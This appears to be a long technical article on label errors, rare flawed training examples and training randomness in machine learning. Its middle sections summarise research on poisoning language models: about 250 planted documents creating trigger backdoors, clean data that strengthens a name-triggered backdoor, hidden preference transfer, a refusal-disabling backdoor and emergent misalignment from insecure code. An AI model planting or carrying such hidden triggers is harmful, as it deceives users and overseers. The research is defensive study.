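The standard way to search for wrong labels is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed from earlier methods. It compares each label with the prediction of a network that did not train on that example:

1. Divide the data into, say, four parts. Train a network on three of them, have it predict the labels of the fourth, and rotate until every example has a prediction.
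2. For each class $j$, average the probability that the network gives to $j$ over all examples labelled $j$. This average is the threshold $t_j$, which allows for networks being more confident about some classes than others.
3. If an example labelled $i$ gets a probability of at least $t_j$ for another class $j$, count it as a $j$ that somebody mislabelled as $i$. If several classes pass their thresholds, choose the most probable.
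4. Scale these counts to match the number of examples with each label. The result estimates how many errors of each type the dataset contains.
5. Remove the suspects and train again, or ask people to check them.

The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. An image of a leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the chance of each error must be the same for every leopard image. Under this assumption, the method provably finds every error if the network's probabilities are accurate and correct labels are common enough. It also tolerates some inaccuracy in the probabilities.

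The mislabelled dogs violate the assumption. Suppose the dataset has 100,000 pictures, including 10,000 dogs and 10,000 cats, and 600 of the 1,000 small dogs are labelled "cat". If the network's probabilities match the label shares exactly, the thresholds are about 0.97 for "dog" and 0.98 for "cat". The network gives each small dog a probability of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat", both below the thresholds, so confident learning counts none of the 600 errors. Ranking examples by how little probability the network gives to their labels would be worse, because the 400 correct labels would look more suspicious than the 600 wrong ones. If the 600 errors were scattered evenly over the dataset instead, confident learning would find them all.

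In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), Larson and Leach audit a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They report that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong and that the errors run in consistent directions. Of the documents they relabelled that had been marked as letters, 84% were memos. A model trained on these labels learns the wrong convention and predicts it with high confidence, so confident learning could not establish the error rate. Instead, seven students spent about two years checking every document by hand. The best reported model's predictions differ from only 1.2% of the test labels, so they must match most of the wrong ones.

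Confident learning does better on many other datasets. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that on noisy versions of CIFAR-10, the method's estimates ranged from 70% to 101% of the true error rate. On a human-labeled version of the harder CIFAR-100, it estimated an error rate of 35% when the true rate was 41%.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Errors in test data can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten standard datasets, and paid workers to check them. On average, the workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. This put the error rate at an average of at least 3.3%, and at about 6% for ImageNet. A closer review found problems with 16% of the ImageNet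 pictures that the method had not flagged, although many of these simply showed more than one object.

Correcting the label errors in the ImageNet test set hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 pictures with a clear correction, the ranking changed drastically, with NASNet-large falling from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 rising from last to first. ResNet-18 would also overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the full corrected test set if such pictures made up 9% of the set instead of 2.9%. The researchers suggest that larger networks learn more of the annotators' systematic errors. However, they had used a ResNet-50 to flag the pictures, which may have favoured similar networks. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries also came 2nd and 28th, so size can explain only part of the reversal.

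Later audits found more errors but often only modest changes in ranking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a new relabelling that puts ImageNet's error rate at 11.1%. Of the pictures that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Developers who build harder tests from pictures that models fail on therefore also collect wrong labels. In one such test, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label, but correcting the labels moved the ten best models by at most two places.

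The effect was larger in a test of programs that translate questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the programs' rankings before and after the annotation errors were corrected.

Here too, it matters whether the errors follow a pattern. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many wrong labels in tests of language models to mechanical labelling rules and to errors copied from older datasets, which tend to repeat. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes a safety test in which automated judges label the answers. Flipping labels at random in 1,000 simulations left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, but the paper acknowledges that this does not rule out a systematic bias in the judges.

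## How few examples are enough to change behaviour?

Errors that all bias a model in the same direction can do harm even when they are rare, as in the example of the mislabelled dogs. Researchers disagree about what determines how few flawed examples are enough. In some experiments the outcome depends on their absolute number, in others on their share of the dataset, and in others on the clean examples around them.

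### Three marked pictures among 60,000

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few examples are enough to change the behaviour of image classifiers. They used three standard datasets, each with ten classes and 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures, and added a fixed pattern to a few pictures from one class. The pattern was a small mark in some runs and random speckle across the whole picture in others. They left every label correct, so the pattern was only a very rare shortcut for identifying the class.

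To measure whether a network had learned it, they added the same pattern to test pictures. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the chosen class $c$ for a picture $x$, and let $x+m$ be that picture with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test pictures for which

$$f_c(x+m) - f_c(x) > \frac{1}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, a picture counts if the pattern raises the probability by more than ten percentage points.

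With the strongest speckle, raising the number of marked training pictures from zero to three significantly increased the score in all six combinations of dataset and class that the paper highlights. In some cases, one marked picture was enough. Ordinary test accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, including those trained on 1,000 marked pictures.

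A higher probability does not always change the network's answer. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test pictures from the other classes, accuracy began to fall noticeably only when around 10 to 100 training pictures had been marked, which is still at most 0.2% of the data.

They also tried a natural cue. In a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object, they removed every training picture with a certain setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object, such as an aeroplane. They counted how often the network mistook other things in autumn scenes for aeroplanes. Putting back ten photographs significantly increased these mistakes in five of nine trials, so a handful of examples can be enough in real photographs but often is not.

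### Why clean examples may fail to dilute a rare cue

The model with two cues helps to explain how so few pictures can matter. Each example there pulls on a cue's weight in proportion to $1-p$, the probability still given to the wrong answer, and to the size of the cue. If a mark has size $s$ and each training step averages over a batch of $B$ pictures, one marked picture moves the mark's weight by $\eta(1-p)s/B$. With $k$ marked pictures in the dataset, a full pass moves it by about

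$$\frac{\eta\,k\,(1-p)\,s}{B}.$$

This expression does not include the size of the dataset. The cue has size zero in an unmarked picture, so the picture does not change the weight. Adding a million unmarked pictures would not directly undo any change to the weight, although it might make the network more confident, which would make $1-p$ smaller.

Weight decay changes this. It shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, and a pass over $n$ pictures takes $n/B$ steps. The shrinking balances the growth when the mark's weight is

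$$w = \frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{(1-p)\,s}{\lambda}.$$

Now the fraction $k/n$ matters, because more clean pictures mean more shrinking steps between one marked picture and the next. Random noise in the input has a similar effect, since it adds a small, meaningless amount of the pattern to every picture.

Yang and colleagues reached a compatible result for linear regression. The effect of the pattern rises steeply as soon as the marked fraction exceeds zero, and the rise is steeper when the pattern is strong and clean pictures vary little in the pattern's direction. In their experiments with networks, weight decay and input noise of the right strength both lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on marked pictures, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither removed the shortcut completely. Clipping large gradients, another common way to limit the influence of single examples, helped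 only when it also reduced accuracy.

### 250 documents in pretraining

Language models train on far more data than image classifiers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few bad documents among billions of good ones could still change a model's behaviour. They used a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. In this case, the model was meant to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and up to 500 planted documents.

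A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 reliably created the backdoor at every size. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which makes 420,000 tokens in all. The standard training set for each model had about 20 tokens per weight:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share from the 250 documents | One token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

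The effect stayed about the same even though the share fell by a factor of nearly 22, and also when the researchers halved or doubled the clean data for the two smaller sizes.

In a second experiment, they continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of flawed examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of them switched about equally often. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant with eight billion weights.

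Although the number of flawed examples mattered most, the model needed more of them when many shared a batch, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of successive training steps on flawed data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, so the figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining.

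### When the percentage decides

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite, that the effect depends on the share of biased examples rather than their number. Its researchers fine-tuned models on answers to unrelated questions, written by another model that had been told to favour Catholicism. They then tested whether the fine-tuned models had picked up this preference by asking them to name their favourite things. Mixing 2,000 such answers with 3,000 clean ones worked just as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and the share was 40% in both cases. This comparison covers only a twofold change in size, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the clean data a hundredfold in fine-tuning.

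Label noise suggests why the share of biased examples could matter more than their number. If nothing in a question indicates whether its answer will favour Catholicism, the model does best to favour it as often as the training answers do, and doubling both the biased and the clean answers leaves that frequency unchanged. The data in *Phantom Transfer* do not mention Catholicism, so the effect must be less direct, but the clean answers still come from a model without the preference. Replacing those clean answers with biased answers to narrow factual questions made the trait stronger, even though such questions leave little room for bias.

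General damage also depends on the share of corrupted data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes models pretrained on text in which a controlled fraction of tokens was randomly corrupted. It measures the harm by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law in the corrupted fraction. Random corruption has no trigger to limit its effect to a few inputs, so it competes with the clean text everywhere.

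### Clean data that strengthen a flaw

Adding clean examples can leave a flaw unchanged or weaken it, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it makes the flaw much stronger.

In their main experiment, researchers instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, and fine-tuned another fresh copy on the combined set. This copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

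Longer training did not explain the change. Training on the same 5,000 lists alone, for as many steps as with the full mixture, still produced no German. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the effect in all nine settings. The clean data also had to resemble the flawed data, because replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate back to zero.

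The same thing happened with flaws that a reader could see. When the training data included 600 answers giving Michael outdated bird names, at most 10% of the model's answers to Michael sounded like the 19th century. Adding 20,000 current bird names for users called James or Alice raised the figure to 72%, though the automated judge was lenient. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The network then mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, it mistook 60.5%. Adding the same number of other correctly labelled digits instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the effect depended on which clean pictures they added.

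Clarke and colleagues suggest that the result depends on which feature of the examples the model learns to associate with the trait. In the flawed lists, German always appears with both the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers. The task takes up most of the example and the name is one word, so training links German mainly to the task. Ordinary conversation contains no number lists, so the trait does not appear there. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. This resembles gradient starvation, in that the task suppresses learning about the name until the clean data makes the task a less reliable predictor of German. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals. If a light and a tone always precede food together, an animal may learn only about the light, until the light starts to appear without food.

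Their regression model turns this into a formula. For $n_p$ flawed and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $c$ is much larger because the trigger is a small part of the input. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ from the paper, and $q=1$, the formula can stand beside the measured rates of German answers:

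| Flawed examples | Clean examples | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 59% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |

Only the general shape of the formula's result is informative, because the formula calculates a different quantity from the one measured and its constants were chosen freely. For a fixed total of 30,000, the formula predicts a peak at about half flawed data, while the measured peak was at 30%. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned German from about 50,000 flawed lists with no clean data.

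These experiments used small models, mostly fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights. The German backdoor never appeared when training used plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

### What could reconcile these results

The formula contains the rule about counts as a special case. When clean data on the same task are plentiful, the last term disappears and

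$$L \approx \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p},$$

which depends only on the number of flawed examples. Souly and colleagues probably worked in this range from the start. Their pretraining data contained billions of tokens of ordinary text without the trigger. In fine-tuning, they paired the flawed examples with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. The contrast was therefore already there, and further clean data had little to add.

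In *Phantom Transfer*'s main datasets, by contrast, no cue in the prompt separated the biased answers from the clean ones. The model could not learn to be biased only in some conversations, so training on clean answers worked directly against the bias. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on subliminal learning that fits this account. When a quarter of the data in that experiment came from an unbiased model, the trait almost stopped passing on.

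A behaviour tied to a recognisable context should then depend only weakly on the share of flawed data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. When given instructions that set up a coding task, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time if 20% of the data was insecure code, and 25.0% if 90% was. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 31.2% to 43.3% over the same range. On some questions, GPT-4o became less harmful as the share of insecure code grew.

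This explanation does not fully account for some results. Clarke and colleagues also cite a study of preference data in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was flawed, even though it had a trigger. The flaw may be harder to pass on in that setting because it first has to change the reward model. In their own experiments, the German backdoor weakened when the flawed examples were so diluted that a batch contained less than one on average.

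Cues that separate two groups of examples can also be accidental. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that misbehaved after narrow fine-tuning and seemed to recover after a few good examples. The researchers later traced most of this quick recovery to a difference in answer length. When they made the lengths similar, the models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed. Before concluding that a few examples repaired or ruined a model, researchers therefore need to check what else set those examples apart.

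The dependence on contrast also makes it risky to test a suspicious batch of data on its own. A side effect like those Ye and colleagues found would probably fade in a mixture of two million examples if nothing distinguished the batch from the rest. But if the batch had a distinctive format and the rest contained similar tasks without that format, the side effect could survive or grow, and appear only in that format.

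### Does a larger model need fewer examples?

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) examines how susceptibility to poisoned data changes with model size, using 24 models from eight families with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. In one scenario, which involves no attacker, a company wants a politically balanced assistant for editing news, but the articles it collects happen to lean to one side. To imitate this, the researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden and the rest were passages from books.

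Larger models learned more of the hostility on average. The relationship was statistically significant after five passes through the data ($p=0.02$) but not after one ($p=0.40$). Among the commercial models tested, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models learned less, perhaps because the smallest model was unusually susceptible.

The scenario is less realistic than it looks, because the book passages contain little about Biden. A real collection of news would include favourable and neutral articles about him, which would counteract the hostile ones. The experiment therefore shows how quickly models learn an opinion when almost nothing in the data contradicts it. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, which would apply to useful material as much as to bias.

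Later evidence on model size is mixed. *Phantom Transfer* tested hidden preferences for 30 public figures, and more of them took hold in a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights than in those with 12 or 4 billion. But *ToxScreen* (2026), which planted several behaviours in models with 1 to 70 billion weights, found no consistent trend. A tendency to express a certain sentiment took hold at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed at 7 and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B resisted a backdoor that made other models misclassify text, yet was the most susceptible to one that stopped it from refusing requests. Yang and colleagues found that image networks with more weights did not always learn rare shortcuts more easily. Larger models seem to pick up such behaviours more easily on average, but the model family and the behaviour can matter more than size.

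### Thresholds in data mixtures

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that learning from a small part of a dataset can start abruptly. An effect that grew gradually with the amount of flawed data would give some warning. The researchers wrote biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date and employer, mixed them into ordinary web text, and tested how many details a model could recall.

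A model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people while biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training data. Above 30%, its accuracy began to climb. A model with 410 million weights and four times as many people to learn had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up as much as 30% of the data, but 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the smaller model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

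Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever lowers the loss most for the space it takes. As long as another bit of capacity saves more loss on web text than on biographies, the biographies get nothing. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so the next bit saves less there and rare facts become worth storing. If the loss on web text falls with model size $M$ as $M^{-\alpha}$, a fact must make up at least a share

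$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

of the training data. Their measurements of $\alpha$ predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the observed thresholds gave 1.15. At the observed value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

This law can partly explain why 250 documents were enough at every model size, even though it concerns shares. Souly and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more data, so the planted documents' share fell 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The threshold would fall about 35-fold over the same range, so a fixed number of documents would still be enough. But the law does not explain why changing the clean data made so little difference when model size stayed the same. A backdoor is also a single rule that takes little capacity, unlike hundreds of thousands of separate biographies.

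Because of the threshold, a model can learn more biographies when its training data contains fewer of them. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, the larger model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. Accuracy was 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but near zero when they kept 62.5%, because each biography was again too rare. If false facts behave like the invented biographies, removing some of them from a dataset could help a model learn the rest, provided that false facts still made up the same share of the data.

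Real data are less uniform, and if thresholds differ from fact to fact, the overall curve could be gradual. But for questions about facts in Wikipedia, the researchers again found that larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could answer questions about less popular subjects, roughly following a power law. They warn that a small model's results on a small part of the data may be of little use in predicting a larger model's results. A developer who uses a small model to check a dataset could miss a flaw that a full-sized model would learn.

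## How much depends on chance in sampling and training?

Chance affects a model while people collect its examples, and again during training.

Collecting examples can create a shortcut by accident. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, and three of its pictures contain a lens flare that has nothing to do with the class. The chance that all three belong to the same class is 1 in 100. If the dataset has 1,000 such features, each in three pictures, about ten of them will appear in only one class by luck. Yang and colleagues found that three pictures with a strong enough pattern can affect a network's predictions, so some of these coincidences could too. A larger dataset would supply counterexamples for these ten features, but it would also contain new features that appear only three times.

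Training can then give different results even if nobody changes a single example.

### Many models fit the same data equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. These models may behave differently on other inputs, and the procedure provides no basis for choosing between them.

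In the pet photographs, the background was the better cue, so every run should learn the same fault. The stars and moons example is closer to underspecification, because shape and position both always gave the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a mismatch between training data and later use cannot explain all failures, because identically trained models would then fail in the same way.

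They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person at first infects $\beta$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average, so early cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal only this difference. Cases grow by about 22% a day both with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But by the standard formula, 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second. A program that fits the early counts may return either pair, depending on where its search starts.

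To test real networks, the researchers trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 50 times on the same data and changed only the seed. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights, varying the seed and the way they drew the new starting weights. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

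| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the runs differed over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, about one run in 20 falls outside the range from 15% to 24%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures had no clear correlation with accuracy on the altered ones, so it does not help a developer pick a run that does well on them. Scores on pictures of objects in unusual settings varied less, but two ResNet-50 networks still disagreed on 51% of these pictures on average, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same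 kinds of object.

The evidence from medical networks is weaker. Ten networks that detected an eye disease caused by diabetes differed only in some of their starting weights. Their scores varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test ($p = 0.007$). Ten networks for skin conditions also varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four types analysed.

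D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and compared the results across many professions with the real share of women in each. The correlation was 0.3 in some runs and 0.7 in others, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others trained on the same text.

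### How a tiny difference grows

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice with identical settings, except that one weight differed by the smallest amount the computer could store. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both networks finished at about 90% accuracy. But across many such runs, each with a different weight changed, the final networks varied roughly as much as networks with entirely different starting weights. Two networks with entirely different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of test pictures on average, although each was wrong on only about 10%.

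Because of this sensitivity, a fixed seed may not be enough to repeat a run exactly. Fast graphics-card software can give slightly different results for the same calculation, and this alone caused as much variation as new starting weights. Engineers can switch this behaviour off in the software that Summers and Dinneen tested, but runs are then around 15% slower.

The formula for a training step shows how a difference can grow. If two runs have weights $\theta$ and $\theta + \delta$, a step on the same batch changes the difference to approximately

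$$\delta' \approx (I - \eta H)\,\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves upwards, as in a bowl, small steps shrink the difference. If it curves downwards, as on a ridge, each step enlarges it. At a growth of 1% per step, the difference becomes about 21,000 times as large in 1,000 steps. The loss of a linear model has no ridges, and Summers and Dinneen found that two linear models stayed close together after the same tiny change.

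Larger networks follow this formula only loosely. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image network at different points in training, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. They averaged the two sets of weights in different proportions. If the averages have a much higher loss than either network, the two networks have ended up in different valleys of the loss. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to cause this, but small changes made after just 0.5% of training had much less effect. The distance between the networks did not grow exponentially, which it would have done if $H$ had stayed the same.

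Summers and Dinneen found a much longer sensitive period. When they introduced randomness only after the first 50 of 500 epochs, final accuracy varied nearly as much as when randomness was present from the start. Their networks kept receiving random disturbances, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. The results may differ because a network can absorb one small disturbance but not thousands.

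Fine-tuning is usually much more stable, because it starts from a trained network. However, Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable when they were fine-tuned, for example on mathematics problems.

### The order of the examples

Data order can bias a model even if the examples are balanced. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at zero. Half of the examples pull it towards +1 and half towards −1, and each step moves it a tenth of the remaining distance. After 50 positive examples followed by 50 negative ones, the weight is −0.99. In the reverse order, it ends at +0.99. If the two kinds alternate, it stays within 0.1 of zero.

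The first batch moves the weights, so the model computes its gradient for the second batch at a different point. For two batches A and B with losses $L_A$ and $L_B$, the final weights in the two orders differ by about

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\nabla L_A - H_A\nabla L_B).$$

With random shuffling, such differences mostly cancel over many steps. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) shows how large the effect can be when they don't. Small networks were trained on 0.3% of all possible problems in arithmetic with remainders. When the order was reshuffled every epoch, a network solved only 0.30% of new problems after 5,000 epochs. With either of two fixed orders, one of them random, networks reached 99.5% within 660 epochs. Another order prevented learning altogether. This is an extreme result on an artificial task, but inspecting the examples alone could not have revealed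 which network would succeed.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that data order had a strong effect in a more practical setting. They trained a small network to predict from census data whether people had high incomes, and measured how much its error rates differed between women and men. Across 50 runs with the same data order but different starting weights, this gap rose and fell almost in step from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94 between runs. With the same starting weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04.

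The most recent batches had the greatest influence. The researchers gave trained networks one more epoch on the same examples, rearranged so that the final batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and other women. This reduced the gap about as well as established methods for making models fairer, with little change in overall performance. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the network's predictions about them changed almost twice as often as those about any other group.

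Summers and Dinneen found that data order, starting weights and other sources of chance had similar effects on accuracy. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same for language models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects added up as independent errors, changing both would give about 0.0105, so either source alone produces most of the variation. Summers and Dinneen shrank the step size during training, which would weaken the influence of the last batches. This may be why data order mattered less in their experiments than in the census experiment.

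### Why one comparison can mislead

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 3% of test questions. A company fine-tunes five copies of it on the same new dataset with different random seeds, and their failure rates are 2%, 3%, 2%, 14% and 4%. The average is 5%. If the company had trained only the first copy, it might have concluded that the dataset made the chatbot safer, but with only the fourth, it would have concluded that the dataset made the chatbot almost five times as harmful.

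More test questions would not solve the problem. If $R$ runs each answer $m$ questions, the variance of the average failure rate is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rm},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, here 5.1 percentage points, and $p$ is the average failure rate. With one run and 1,000 questions, the second term adds an error of about 0.7 points. Using 100,000 questions would reduce that to 0.07 points but leave the 5.1 points unchanged.

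Five runs may also be too few. If one run in five goes badly wrong, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all look fine, and it takes 14 runs to bring this chance below 5%. But a company that releases one copy mainly needs to test that copy thoroughly. Repeated runs are needed to find out whether the dataset causes the change and whether the next copy is likely to have the same problem.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that a model with seven billion weights, trained with one seed, seemed to improve as its fine-tuning data grew to 2,600 examples. Its score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 (lower is better), and the improvement from one of the increases in data was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the training with three new seeds, the average score hardly changed with dataset size. The significance test had accounted for chance in the choice of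 test questions, but not in training.

Repeating every run takes a lot of compute, so Ganesh and colleagues looked for a substitute. They found that the fairness gap varied as much across the later epochs of one run as across the final networks of many runs. Testing 50 saved versions from a single run therefore showed much the same variation as training 50 networks. This works because the gap depended on the most recent batches. It would fail for any behaviour that becomes fixed early in training.

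### Side effects in repeated fine-tuning runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on harmless instructions and answers, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured how many of 440 harmful requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a model with one billion weights fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this difference probably came from the test, because models choose their words partly at random and the same model scored differently when retested. However, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful than the originals for every combination.

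Emergent misalignment is less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code, with two seeds each. An automated judge rated the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points worse the insecure-code version scored, for the five models with a significant effect on at least one seed:

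| Model | Weights | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the five models showed the effect with both seeds. A researcher using only seed 100 would have missed it in the other three, although their scores also moved in the harmful direction. The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. In Qwen3-235B, the last saved version without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other.

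But chance does not make every outcome possible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong examples. Ye and colleagues found datasets with side effects by testing a model with 1.7 billion weights. Many of these datasets also had side effects in models of other families and sizes, so those effects did not depend on a single unusual run.

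### Do larger models or more data reduce the variation?

van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 to 410 million weights, ten for each of five sizes. Training usually went very similarly with every seed, but a few runs were outliers.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these models to study when particular abilities appear. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, they tested whether a model could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, depending on their seed. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

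*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the models became more alike because they all learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. For rare words, models differed more at the end of training than at the start. Average agreement can therefore hide large differences in unusual cases, much as overall accuracy did for the smallest group in the census data.

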